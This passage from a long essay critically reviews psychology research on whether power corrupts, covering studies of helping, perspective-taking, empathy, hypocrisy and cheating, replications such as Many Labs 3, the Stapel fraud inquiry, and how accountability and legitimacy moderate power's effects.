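The effect of power on helping did seem to depend on whether other people could see. The powerful were more helpful than the powerless by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see, and less helpful by 0.37 when they could not, although the second difference was just short of statistical significance. This pattern would make sense if power made people keener on rewards, including a good reputation. But the figure for visible helping comes from only ten comparisons. Four of these belong to a thesis and a journal article with the same surname, group sizes and proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted two experiments twice. Their list of results also contains more than a dozen negative effects with wholly positive confidence intervals, which cannot be right, so the average of roughly zero needs checking too.

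### How weak experiments can add up to a well-supported theory

The theory makes predictions about mood and attention as well as risk, so it could be right that powerful people are happier but wrong that they take more risks. Khademi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the research on power posing, the idea that standing in an expansive posture makes people bolder. In later replications, people who struck the pose said they felt more powerful but took no more risks.

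Many of the pooled studies also involved no experiment. If a survey finds that people who feel powerful speak up more at work, power may have made them outspoken, but outspoken people may also feel more powerful or win promotion more easily. Adding more surveys doesn't rule out this selection explanation. When the same person rates both her power and her behaviour, a flattering view of herself can also raise both scores. Wei and Jiao explain in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, the 2024 preprint of their paper, that their category of felt power combines such questionnaires with priming experiments. So the figure of 0.23 could reflect a real effect of power, differences between people, demand effects or a mixture.

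Selective publication can inflate an average as well. The original golf experiment had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.38, so an effect much smaller than the reported 0.71 would not have been statistically significant. If journals mainly accept significant results, small experiments get published mostly when they happen to find a large effect, and a meta-analysis of them gives a precise estimate that is too high. Wei and Jiao looked for this bias and concluded that it was small. But one of their two main checks was the fail-safe number, which is the number of unpublished studies with no effect needed to make the average non-significant. For approach behaviour it was 8,620, which makes a true average of zero unlikely but doesn't show how much selective publication has inflated the estimate. For helping, the bias seems less of a concern, since about a third of the comparisons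 Zhu and colleagues collected were unpublished and gave similar results.

Many studies of power also lack a neutral comparison group. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 64 per cent compared powerful people only with powerless ones. Such studies cannot show which group changed, yet in more than half of them the researchers attributed the difference to high power. That can be misleading. In preliminary tests by Khademi and colleagues, people who wrote about having power rated their feeling of power at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people who wrote about a trip to the grocery store and 2.6 for people who wrote about someone having power over them. More than half of the gap between the powerful and the powerless came from making people feel powerless.

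This matters because the claim that power corrupts is about what happens to an ordinary person who gains power. If powerless people are timid and everyone else behaves alike, a comparison of the two extremes will still make the powerful look bold. In an earlier conference paper, *Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* (2016), Schaerer and colleagues found that studies comparing a powerful group only with a neutral one also overestimate the effect of high power. The safest design has all three groups, but only 17 per cent of the studies in the 2018 review used it.

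Finally, the theory is flexible about what counts as approach. Wei and Jiao classed helping as inhibited behaviour because it involves paying attention to others, so they expected powerful people to help less. They found a slight tendency in that direction, but it was not quite significant. By contrast, Tyler Sabey, who led the largest meta-analysis, lists helping among the things powerful people do more, along with speaking up and acting boldly, in *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business. Neither result supports the theory very much if both can count in its favour.

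### Whether power amplifies existing traits

Sabey interprets power as strengthening whatever tendencies a person already has. He compares it to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". On this view, power makes an aggressive person more dangerous but does not corrupt a decent one. He links power to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment as well as to helping, and therefore advises companies to choose people with good tendencies or train them before giving them power.

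The idea is attractive because it would explain why power seems to improve some people and ruin others. It also combines two of the explanations of corruption, since power would change people's behavior and their earlier character would decide the direction. However, an increase in both helping and aggression is not enough to establish it, because power could make everyone somewhat more active, so that the same people helped more and lost their tempers more. To show amplification, researchers would have to measure a trait first, assign power at random, and find that power widened the difference in behavior between people high and low in the trait.

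The second Swiss pay experiment came close to this, because the researchers had tested the leaders' honesty in advance. If power amplifies character, the honest and dishonest leaders should have acted less and less alike as their power increased, but there was no sign that they did. The testosterone results fit the idea better.

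## Power and empathy: the letter-on-the-forehead experiment

Power might also make people less aware of others, which could lead them to do harm without wanting to. A manager who doesn't see that an employee is frightened may go on bullying her without realising it, and a minister who can't imagine how a law looks to the people under it will probably write a worse one.

The best-known evidence comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), by Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld. In their first experiment, 57 students did the usual priming task, writing about either having power or lacking it. Each then drew a capital E on their forehead. An E with its prongs pointing to the writer's left reads correctly to someone facing the writer, while one with its prongs pointing right reads correctly only from the writer's own perspective. Of the students who had written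 about having power, 33 per cent drew the E from their own perspective, compared with 12 per cent of those who had written about lacking it.

The sample was so small that the difference was only about half a dozen people, and it was barely statistically significant. Two-thirds of the powerful group still drew the letter so that an onlooker could read it. The experiment also had no neutral group, so remembering powerlessness may have caused the whole difference.

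Galinsky and his colleagues used the task to measure whether people adopt someone else's viewpoint without being told to, not whether they can, since presumably almost anyone could draw the E for an onlooker on request. The measure is also crude. Each person gives one of two answers, and the hand movement people normally use to write an E produces one that looks backwards to an onlooker, so a student who was merely distracted would seem self-centred. Self-consciousness also affects the result. R. Glen Hass, who introduced the task in 1984, found that people drew the E for an onlooker more often when a camera was pointing at them. Someone who has just written about being at another person's mercy may do the same because she is worried about how she looks, rather than out of consideration.

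Psychologists now have finer measures of perspective-taking. Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Is implicit level 2 visual perspective taking embodied*, timed how quickly participants recognised rotated letters when another person happened to be in the scene. Participants recognised a letter faster when it looked more upright to the other person than to them, and more slowly when it looked less upright. The test gives many measurements per participant and is much harder to fake than the letter on the forehead.

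In two other experiments in the 2006 paper, powerful participants were more likely to forget that other people lacked information they had themselves. In another, they made more mistakes than a neutral group in identifying emotions from faces. In a questionnaire study, people who generally felt powerful reported taking other people's perspectives less often.

### The sarcastic email

Researchers have since run a very large replication of one of the two experiments on information. In the original, 42 students wrote about having or lacking power and then read a story in which they and a colleague had a bad meal at a restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend. The colleague emailed the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way to tell. The students then rated how sincere the friend would think the message was,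 with higher numbers meaning more sincere. Those who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for those who had written about lacking it. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.41.

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 3*, at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. They mainly wanted to test whether psychology results depend on when in the semester students take part, and did not choose the experiment because they doubted it. They asked the original researchers for each study they repeated for materials and advice. Among 2,969 people, the averages were 3.75 for the powerful group and 3.80 for the powerless group, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). Only one of the 21 samples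 showed a significant difference in the original direction. Ebersole and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that power affects perspective-taking.

The powerful students in 2006 gave almost exactly the same average answer as everyone in the replication. The unusual group was the powerless students, who numbered about twenty. So even if the original difference was more than chance, the new figures are no reason to think that power caused it.

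Participants in the replication did up to ten tasks in one session, which may have weakened the essay's effect. But they were evidently paying attention, because they showed a large Stroop effect, meaning that they were slower to name the colour of a word when the word named a different colour. Ebersole and colleagues also found no sign that power had a larger effect on those who wrote longer essays.

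The replication is strong evidence against the email result, but it did not include the forehead task. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists *Many Labs 3* as the only attempt to repeat any part of *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. The evidence for the forehead result therefore still comes mainly from the original 57 students, and that experiment used the same writing task that failed in the larger study.

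### Reading other people's emotions

People often use "empathy" for several abilities, and a person can have one without the others. The handbook chapter *Empathy* (2016) distinguishes understanding what others think and feel, sharing their feelings, and being moved to help them. Understanding can mean either taking someone's viewpoint or reading their emotions. A good con artist does both without caring about his victim. Bombari and colleagues (2013) note in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* that the forehead task does not measure how accurately anyone reads emotions.

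Studies conflict on how power affects people's ability to read emotions. Galinsky and his co-authors found that power made people worse at it, while Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) found the opposite in *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*. In the first of their four studies, 76 people interacted in positions of high or low power. The second used word priming with 134 people, and the third asked 96 people to remember a time when they felt powerful or powerless. Because the first study gave people actual positions, the results do not depend on priming alone.

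The memory task may be part of the trouble. Bombari and colleagues point out that researchers don't control how participants remember the event. Someone who dwells on its circumstances may get into a frame of mind that helps with working out what others think. For instance, a participant writing about a difficult boss could easily end up guessing what the boss wanted.

The effect of power may also depend on the person. *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy* (2011), by Côté, Kraus and colleagues, reports three studies in which concern for others was more strongly linked to reading emotions accurately among people with more power. The first measured power by how powerful people generally felt, and used a heart measure as a proxy for concern. In the second, an experiment, putting people in a caring frame of mind made them better at judging a stranger's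 emotions, but only if the researchers had also made them feel powerful. The third measured power by employees' seniority, and tested how well they read emotions with a standard test.

This is some of the better evidence that power amplifies existing tendencies, though it seems to conflict with the Swiss pay experiment, where honesty gave no protection against corruption as power grew. Both findings can hold, because a caring boss may read her staff more accurately and still take their money. But this evidence comes from an experiment that created both the caring and the sense of power, so it doesn't show that a naturally kind person becomes more perceptive after a promotion.

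### Feeling concern

The most careful study of concern for others, *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues, 2008), paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex. The students first answered questions about how much power they generally had in their relationships, such as whether they could get others to do what they wanted. Each student then spent about five minutes telling their partner about an event from the past five years that had caused them great suffering. After each story, both people rated their feelings.

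The table shows how the listeners' responses changed as the talkers' distress increased. A figure of 0.36 means that when the talker's distress was one standard deviation higher, the listener's response was 0.36 standard deviations higher.

| Listener's response | Less powerful listeners | More powerful listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Own distress | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Compassion | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Heart rhythm associated with calming oneself | −0.22 | 0.37 |

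Only the three figures above 0.3 differ clearly from zero. Less powerful listeners became more upset and more compassionate as the talker's distress grew, while more powerful listeners did not. Independent raters judged that the powerful listeners had heard slightly more intense stories, so milder stories cannot explain the difference. Powerful listeners also began the conversation in a better mood, but the results stayed the same when the researchers allowed for that.

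Powerful listeners seemed to notice the distress about as well as the others did. The correlation between the talker's own rating of distress and the listener's guess was 0.22 for powerful listeners and 0.24 for the others. Their heart rhythms also suggest that powerful listeners calmed themselves more as the talker became more upset, which they would have had no reason to do if they had noticed nothing. But they were less interested in getting to know the talkers, and the talkers felt less connected to them.

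Van Kleef and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in motivation. This is plausible, but correlations of 0.22 and 0.24 mean that both groups read distress poorly, and a study of this size could easily have missed a modest difference between them. The researchers also asked about interest in the partner after the conversations, so a lack of compassion may have caused the lack of interest. Most importantly, the researchers did not give the students any power. People who are less easily moved by others may come to feel powerful because they get their way more easily, which would be selection, or at least a difference that was there from the start.

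In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) randomly assigned 146 students in China to write about either controlling others or being controlled. The students then rated statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions" on a seven-point scale. The powerful group averaged 4.14 and the powerless group 5.33, a difference of 1.45 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a short writing task. The students also took a sorting test that uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate violence with bad things. Both groups made the association, but it was weaker in the powerful group.

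The essay changed the students' ratings of their own empathy by about twice as many points as their ratings of their own power, which is odd if feeling powerful is what reduced their empathy. There was no neutral group, and the students rated their power immediately before their empathy, the order that makes a hypothesis easiest to guess. Such a demand effect is less likely to explain the reaction times, but those concern attitudes to violence, and a person can dislike violence without being sensitive to anyone's feelings. Other work suggests that power affects concern as well. At a 2023 conference, Luo and Schnall presented *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, five studies in which powerful participants had less empathy for pain, though how much less depended on their personalities.

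### Watching a hand squeeze a ball

Brain research seems to avoid the need for self-reports. When people watch someone move, their own motor system tends to become active as if they were about to make the same movement. Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014), in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others*, tested whether power weakens this "motor resonance". Participants did the same writing task, this time with a neutral group, and then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic pulses to measure activity in the motor system. Resonance was lower in the powerful group than in the powerless group.

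The Association for Psychological Science reported the result under the headline *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* and said that feeling powerful "can actually impede the brain's empathic functioning". This overstates the finding, because squeezing a ball expresses no suffering and the experiment did not show that people with less resonance cared less about anyone. Calling the effect neural also doesn't make it deeper or more permanent, since a few minutes of writing produced it.

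It is also doubtful that power weakens mirroring in general. The experiments in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (2016) relied on people's tendency to copy hand movements they see, even when copying interferes with their task. In one experiment, participants primed with power copied as much as those primed with powerlessness. The group primed with power responded more slowly overall, perhaps because they were less attentive or less motivated.

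### Unable or unwilling

Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers behind the ball-squeezing study, thinks that powerful people can still empathize because everyone has the necessary mental equipment, but that using it depends on motivation (The Varsity, *Being richer makes us worse people study says*, 2014). In Guinote's view, power sharpens people's pursuit of their goals, so powerful people can be very attentive to someone who matters to those goals. She builds on the work of the psychologist Susan Fiske, who suggested that powerful people pay less attention to others because they are overloaded, do not depend on those people, or have dominant personalities and do not want to pay attention.

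This would explain much of the conflicting evidence. A student with power over nobody in the room has little reason to study a stranger's face, whereas someone in a caring frame of mind has a reason to. But the explanation can be made to fit any result afterwards, by assuming that reading others well served powerful people's goals when they did it and didn't when they failed to. To test it, researchers have to specify the goal in advance.

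Suppose researchers randomly put some people in charge of a group, give others no special role, and ask all of them to judge what strangers in a video are feeling. Half of the people in charge and half of the others earn money for every correct answer. If power has reduced the ability to read emotions, the people in charge will do worse even when paid for accuracy. If it has reduced only their motivation, payment should close the gap. The videos would have to be difficult, because if everyone who was paid got nearly everything right, the gap could disappear even if power had reduced ability.

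Researchers studying wealth have tried something similar, using a prompt instead of payment. Babcock, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement*, repeated a study in which participants could take money from one person to give larger sums to three others. In the original, richer people took more, but not if they had first imagined how the loser would feel. The first replication, with 226 people, did not find this pattern, but the second, with 295, found a similar one. The combined results of all three studies left open whether the effect was substantial or close to zero. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about power over others, and taking the money was not selfish, since the participants gained nothing from it.

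Payment is a weaker test of concern, because people can pretend to care. A better test is whether they help when doing so requires a sacrifice and earns them no credit. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) comes closer to this test by examining helpful behaviour that could not improve the helper's standing. As its title indicates, power encouraged such behaviour more than status did. This is evidence against the idea that powerful people are considerate only for the sake of their reputation, but a comparison with status does not show how they differ from people who have neither.

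The experiments made people feel powerful only briefly, and comparing senior employees with junior ones cannot show whether the senior ones have changed. Over twenty years, a lack of motivation could turn into a lack of ability. A ruler who never needs to work out what his servants feel gets no practice at it, and servants who fear him will not tell him when he is wrong. To detect this loss of ability, researchers would have to test the same people before they took office and again years later, paying them for accuracy both times.

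## Power, hypocrisy and rule-breaking

Unlike the pay experiments, a test of cheating can offer powerful and powerless people the same gain for breaking the rules. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky ran such a test in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010). They also asked whether power makes people stricter about other people's conduct, as when a politician denounces government waste but spends public money on himself.

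Lammers and colleagues defined hypocrisy as failing to follow moral rules that one holds other people to. By this definition, a man who pads his expenses and thinks everyone may do the same is dishonest but not a hypocrite. They expected power to make people judge others more harshly and behave more laxly themselves.

### Dice that nobody else could see

In the first experiment, 61 Dutch students sat in closed cubicles and wrote the usual priming essay about having or lacking power. Half then rated how unacceptable it is to claim more travel expenses than one has paid. The rest rolled two ten-sided dice for a number from 0 to 99, reported the result themselves, and received that many tickets in a lottery for prizes of €100, €50 and €25.

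Nobody could catch an individual cheat, because anyone who reported 93 might really have rolled it. But honest rolls average 49.5, so a large group that reports much more than this must include some cheats. Suppose a share *q* of the group ignores the dice and claims 99 tickets, while everyone else is honest. The group's average will then be about

(1 − *q*) · 49.5 + *q* · 99 = 49.5 · (1 + *q*)

An average of 59 would mean that about a fifth of the group had cheated in this way, though more people each adding a few tickets could produce the same average. Lammers and colleagues adapted the method from the economists Fischbacher and Heusi. The method's advantage is that participants know they can't be caught, so they have little reason to behave well to impress the experimenter.

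The students who had written about having power claimed more tickets than those who had written about lacking it (*p* = 0.04). They also judged padded expenses more harshly, though that difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.08). A combined test gave stronger evidence that power moved the two measures in opposite directions (*p* = 0.009).

However, the method works poorly in small groups, and only about 15 students in each power group rolled the dice. The average of 15 honest rolls can easily fall anywhere between 35 and 64, and two honest groups of that size will differ by 21 tickets or more about one time in twenty. The paper compares the two groups with each other but reports no test of either against the honest average. No student both judged the expenses and rolled the dice, so the experiment could not show that any individual was a hypocrite. At most, it shows that power made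 one set of students judge expenses more strictly and a different set claim more tickets.

### Speeding, tax and a stolen bicycle

The next three experiments used the same scale for judgments of oneself and of others. In Experiment 2, 42 students were randomly assigned to be prime ministers or civil servants under their direction in a simulated bureaucracy. They then judged whether someone late for an appointment may break the speed limit on a quiet road. The 88 students in Experiment 3 did the writing task and judged whether someone may leave spare-time wages off a tax return. In Experiment 4, 42 students solved a word-search puzzle designed to bring power or powerlessness to mind. They then judged whether someone who needs a bicycle but cannot afford one may keep a stolen bicycle that the thief has abandoned, instead of taking it to the police.

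Half of the students in each experiment rated how acceptable the act would be if they did it themselves, and the other half rated it for someone else. Experiment 5 used the bicycle again but changed the writing task. The table gives average ratings from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable), so a positive difference means students rated the act as more acceptable for themselves than for others.

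| Experiment | Students' power | Own act | Someone else's act | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: speeding | High | 7.63 | 6.33 | 1.30 | 0.02 |
| 2: speeding | Low | 7.23 | 7.33 | −0.10 | not significant |
| 3: tax | High | 7.57 | 6.63 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 3: tax | Low | 6.84 | 7.70 | −0.86 | 0.03 |
| 4: bicycle | High | 4.43 | 2.93 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| 4: bicycle | Low | 3.16 | 4.70 | −1.54 | 0.04 |
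| 5: bicycle, deserved position | High | 6.90 | 5.09 | 1.81 | 0.06 |
| 5: bicycle, deserved position | Low | 4.38 | 4.69 | −0.31 | 0.72 |
| 5: bicycle, undeserved position | High | 3.87 | 6.00 | −2.13 | 0.01 |
| 5: bicycle, undeserved position | Low | 4.29 | 5.07 | −0.79 | 0.35 |

In Experiments 2 to 4, the powerful students were easier on themselves than on others. In two of the three, the powerless students were harder on themselves, a result that Lammers and colleagues had not expected and called "hypercrisy". Power mainly affected how students judged other people. In the speeding case, for instance, prime ministers and civil servants were similarly lenient with themselves, but the prime ministers were less lenient with others.

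Demand effects are less of a worry here than in most priming research. Each student rated only one kind of act, so they could not see the comparison that mattered. When asked about the study's purpose, none of the students in Experiment 4 had realised that the puzzle was meant to affect their sense of power. But the students were only rating hypothetical acts, so the dice provide the paper's only evidence about behaviour.

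### When power felt undeserved

Lammers and colleagues thought entitlement explained the pattern. People who believe they have earned a high position may feel entitled to set rules for others and bend them a little for themselves. If so, power that feels undeserved should not have this effect.

In Experiment 5, they therefore asked 105 students to write about having or lacking power in a position they either deserved or did not. Students who recalled deserved power were again easier on themselves than on others. Those who recalled undeserved power were harder on themselves, rating keeping the bicycle at 3.87 for themselves and 6.00 for someone else.

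If this is right, a hereditary prince who believes he deserves his power may be more hypocritical than a usurper who believes he doesn't. But the students chose their own memories, and someone asked to recall power she did not deserve may think of a time when she treated another person badly. Guilt about that could make her strict with herself, whether or not she feels entitled.

### Checking the printed figures

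Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. In a comparison of four groups, the degrees of freedom should equal the number of participants minus four, which is 84 for Experiment 3 and 38 for Experiment 4. The paper reports these figures when it compares ratings of people's own acts with ratings of others' acts. But it reports 68 and 70 for the main tests, which examined whether power changed the gap between those ratings. The in-press manuscript has the same figures, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce them.

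The 70 must be a slip, since only 42 students took part and the printed *p*-value and effect size both match 38. The 68 is harder to explain. The printed effect size matches it, but that would mean the test covered 72 students, 16 fewer than the paper says took part. Neither discrepancy matters much for the conclusions, because the results would be significant either way.

A more important discrepancy is in Experiment 5, where the test of whether legitimacy altered the effect of power has a printed *F* of 6.42 (*p* = 0.01). Calculating *F* from the differences in the table and their *t*-values gives about 3.9 (*p* of about 0.05). The evidence for the reversal among powerful students is stronger, as the same calculation gives *p* = 0.002 for the contrast between deserved and undeserved power.

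The *p*-values are also a reason for caution. The four comparisons that showed hypocrisy among the powerful had *p*-values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06. If a true effect is just large enough to produce values like these, an exact repeat will fall short about half the time. Four successes without a clear failure are then not much more likely than four heads in a row. Such a run can happen by luck, but also when researchers leave out failed attempts or try several analyses and report the best one.

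### A co-author who invented data

The second author, Diederik Stapel, was a Dutch social psychologist who made up data for years. Tilburg University suspended him in September 2011, after three young researchers reported him, and soon dismissed him. Committees at the three universities where he had worked then examined all his publications. Willem Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, counted 55 fraudulent publications out of 137, and another 10 with serious evidence of fraud.

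The hypocrisy paper was not among them. The committees' final report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012), by the Commissies Levelt, Noort en Drenth, lists it among the papers they examined, without the asterisk that marks proven fraud. Five other papers on power that Stapel wrote with Joris Lammers also have no asterisk. The committees called a paper fraudulent if they had no reasonable doubt that at least one of its studies was. A missing asterisk therefore means only that they could not establish fraud, not that the data were genuine. The Tilburg committee had the data for 38 of the 46 experimental articles it assessed, so it could not check the data for every unmarked paper.

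Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011), an article in Tilburg University's newspaper, quotes an earlier assurance on Lammers' staff page that he had collected the data for the papers listed there or overseen its collection. He said he was unsure of one other article. The newspaper compared his list with Stapel's publications and found only one joint paper missing, about power and income. The committees found no fraud in that paper but did find it in another by the two men, on racial bias in legal decisions, for which Stapel had supposedly collected data from judges. Either the list or the newspaper's comparison was therefore unreliable. Univers' *Levelt* (2012) reported the committees' conclusion that none of Stapel's co-authors took a direct part in the fraud.

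The investigators also found poor research practice in papers that were not fraudulent, and criticised the standards of social psychology as a whole. Their findings suggest that the hypocrisy experiments probably took place, and that the results deserve about as much trust as those of other small priming studies of the time.

### The study that supplied the measure

Experiments 2 to 4 measured hypocrisy as the gap between people's judgments of themselves and of others, a measure taken from work by the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno. In 2007 they had also found that people forgave a selfish act more readily when a member of their own group committed it, even if the group was meaningless. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated that study online with 610 Americans, up from 76 participants in the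 original.

In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants estimated how many dots were on a screen, and researchers then randomly labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". The experiment did not reproduce the original results, although participants showed some favouritism towards their own group. In a second experiment, 606 Democrats and Republicans were instead harsh towards the other party. FORRT's atlas records this as a failed replication and lists no other attempt. Neither experiment involved power, so the failure does not refute Lammers and colleagues, but it does weaken the research they built on.

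### Expensive cars and children's sweets

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reports a better-known set of seven studies on wealth. Dacher Keltner, one of the psychologists behind approach-inhibition theory, was a co-author. In the first two studies, observers stood at road junctions in California and graded passing cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance. Drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut in front of other cars at a four-way stop and to fail to yield to a pedestrian at a crossing. The observers could see the car when they judged its driver's behavior, so their expectations may have affected what they recorded.

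In three other studies, people who placed themselves higher on a social ladder said they were more likely to behave unethically in imagined situations, including one where they could mislead a job candidate about a post that would soon disappear. Another study used a computerised die that always gave a total of 12 over five rolls, so anyone who reported more than 12 had lied. This let the researchers identify individual liars, which was not possible with the Dutch students' dice. People of higher class over-reported more.

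The researchers manipulated class only in the remaining study. They asked some participants to compare themselves with people at the bottom of society, which makes one feel well off, and others to compare themselves with people at the top. They then offered everyone a jar of sweets, supposedly for children in a nearby laboratory. Those who felt well off took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. But the experimenter had told them they could take some, so taking more was greedy at worst.

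*A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) repeated Piff's seventh study four times, with more than 900 people in total, and did not find the same pattern. In the original, higher-class people were more willing than lower-class people to steal cash or overcharge customers at work, but when everyone was first asked to list benefits of greed, lower-class people were just as willing. In one replication, higher-class people were less willing to behave unethically, and in the other three, class made no detectable difference. Listing the benefits of greed did make people more willing to misbehave in three of the four.

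*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (2025) repeated the negotiation with the job candidate. It found no evidence that higher-class people deceived more, and in most samples they deceived less. Evidence from outside this line of research is mixed. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* reviews earlier work, including one study that found more cheating among schoolchildren from richer families and a field experiment in the Netherlands that found no difference between rich and poor.

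Even if the original results had held up, they would be weak evidence about power. Wealth mainly gives people control over their own lives. A retired dentist in a new Mercedes has no power over anyone at work, while a badly paid prison guard has a great deal over the men on his wing. *Social Class and Unethical Behavior* points out that class also comes with a particular upbringing, and with it a sense of what is acceptable. Money also makes penalties easier to bear, since a traffic fine that ruins a cleaner's month hardly affects a surgeon. Piff and colleagues suggest that richer people may face less risk because they have more privacy at work and more means to deal with the consequences, which would be the opportunity explanation.

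### Lying for oneself and lying for others

Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2015), in *Social Class, Power, and Selfishness*, tried to separate class from power. They found that people of higher class cheated more when they themselves gained, while people of lower class cheated more when someone else gained. David Dubois illustrates the difference in INSEAD Knowledge's *Does Social Class Impel Bad Behaviour* with the story of Heinz, who breaks the law unselfishly by stealing a drug he cannot afford in order to save his wife.

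The researchers concluded that a sense of power was responsible. Income mattered but education did not, which fits this conclusion because money buys influence more directly than a degree does. Power itself increased lying for oneself but not for others. On this account, power makes people more selfish without making them more dishonest in general, so a study that only counts lies, and not whom they benefit, could miss its effect. Derek Rucker, the second author, cautioned in Pacific Standard's *Rich or Poor, We All Behave Badly* that neither class nor power determines how a person will behave.

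The 2025 replications did not support the claim about class. People of higher class were no more likely to cheat for themselves than for others. A test of class cannot settle the separate claim about power, but that claim now has less related evidence to support it. Lack of power may also encourage some lies. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links lower power to more "self-promotional lying", in which people make themselves sound more impressive than they are.

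Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell whether someone is lying for himself or for others. Creighton's popes are an example, since a pope who defended the Church by force was also defending his own position. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) suggests why such cases are dangerous. People cheated more readily when their lies also earned money for charity at no cost to themselves. An official who takes a bribe and passes part of it to his party has the same excuse.

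## How legitimacy, accountability and security change what power does

In the last of the hypocrisy experiments, students who remembered having power judged themselves more leniently than others only if they had deserved that power. So the effect of power may depend on how people got it. It may also depend on whether they have to answer to anyone for how they use it, and on how easily they could lose it. A company or a constitution can change these conditions, but nobody has a reliable way to change a leader's character.

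### Power that feels deserved

According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, the hypocrisy researchers looked at legitimacy because of earlier work. That work had suggested that powerful people who think their position is illegitimate are less inclined to take what they want, and less inclined to judge others for doing so.

Four experiments tested how the legitimacy of power affects people's readiness to go after what they want. In some, a memory or a set of words prompted participants to think about legitimate or illegitimate power. In others, participants received a powerful or powerless role, either legitimately or not. The powerful were more ready to act than the powerless when power was legitimate, but when it was illegitimate, the powerless were at least as ready. Willingness to negotiate and to take risks followed the same pattern.

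Here legitimacy made powerful people bolder, which counts against treating it as a safeguard. But the larger experiment with lottery tickets found no such boldness when money was at stake. Outside the laboratory, illegitimate power is also usually less secure. A manager promoted over better-qualified colleagues may hesitate to overrule them out of conscience, because she feels undeserving, or simply because she expects them to fight back.

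### Leaders who have to explain themselves

Accountability normally means answering to someone who can reward, punish or remove the power holder. In her 2009 doctoral thesis, *The Dark Side of Leadership*, Rus tested a much milder form. After a short test, 82 business students were told that because of their results, each would lead three other people, who were in fact fictitious, over a computer network. Half of the leaders could reprimand or fire their subordinates, while the rest could only give feedback.

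The leaders then divided 420 points between themselves and the three subordinates. Each point gave its holder one entry in a lottery for several €50 prizes. Before dividing the points, half of the leaders read that the experimenter would interview them about their reasons. The instructions stressed that the experimenter was not interested in the division itself. The table shows the average number of points the leaders kept.

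| Leader's power | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Could only give feedback | 125 | 124 |
| Could reprimand or fire | 149 | 121 |

All four groups took more than the 105 points an equal split would have given each person. Among the powerful leaders, those who expected an interview took 28 fewer points than those who did not (*p* = 0.001). Expecting an interview made no difference to how much the less powerful leaders took.

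Everyone here divided the same 420 points, so the more powerful leaders had no more to gain than the others, unlike in the Swiss pay experiments. That makes the gap between 149 and 125 better evidence that power changes people, but it is not conclusive. A leader who can fire people has more responsibility and may sincerely think this deserves more pay. Rus herself points out that fairness can justify paying leaders more, so the right division is unclear. Powerful leaders who expected an interview may have checked whether they could defend this argument aloud.

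Rus also asked 166 British managers and supervisors how often in the past year they had done things such as taking credit for their subordinates' work or blaming a subordinate for their own mistake. Feeling powerful was unrelated to this behaviour overall (a correlation of 0.02). But among managers who felt powerful, those who felt more accountable reported less of it, while accountability made no clear difference for those who felt less powerful. This agrees with the experiment, although managers who behave this way may also underreport it in a survey.

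*Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports the same pattern across three studies. In an experiment on executive pay, having to justify decisions at a shareholder meeting also reduced excessive risk-taking.

### Answering for results or for reasons

The leaders in Rus's study expected to answer for how they had made their decisions, which psychologists call process or procedural accountability. Outcome accountability means answering for the result. The difference matters most under moral hazard, where one person can take a risk and others bear most of the loss if it goes badly.

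Suppose a fund manager receives 10 per cent of any gain but pays nothing towards a loss. She is considering an investment with a 40 per cent chance of gaining £30,000 and a 60 per cent chance of losing £40,000. On average, she and her client can expect:

Manager: 0.4 × £3,000 = £1,200

Client: 0.4 × £27,000 − 0.6 × £40,000 = −£13,200

The investment is good for the adviser and terrible for her client. If he looks only at results, he will congratulate her the four times out of ten that it pays off. If he asks how she chose it, he can object even then.

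In *Masters of the Universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied financial decisions made with other people's money. Across three studies with different tasks and samples, power made people more self-serving, but only when they didn't have to answer for how they made their decisions.

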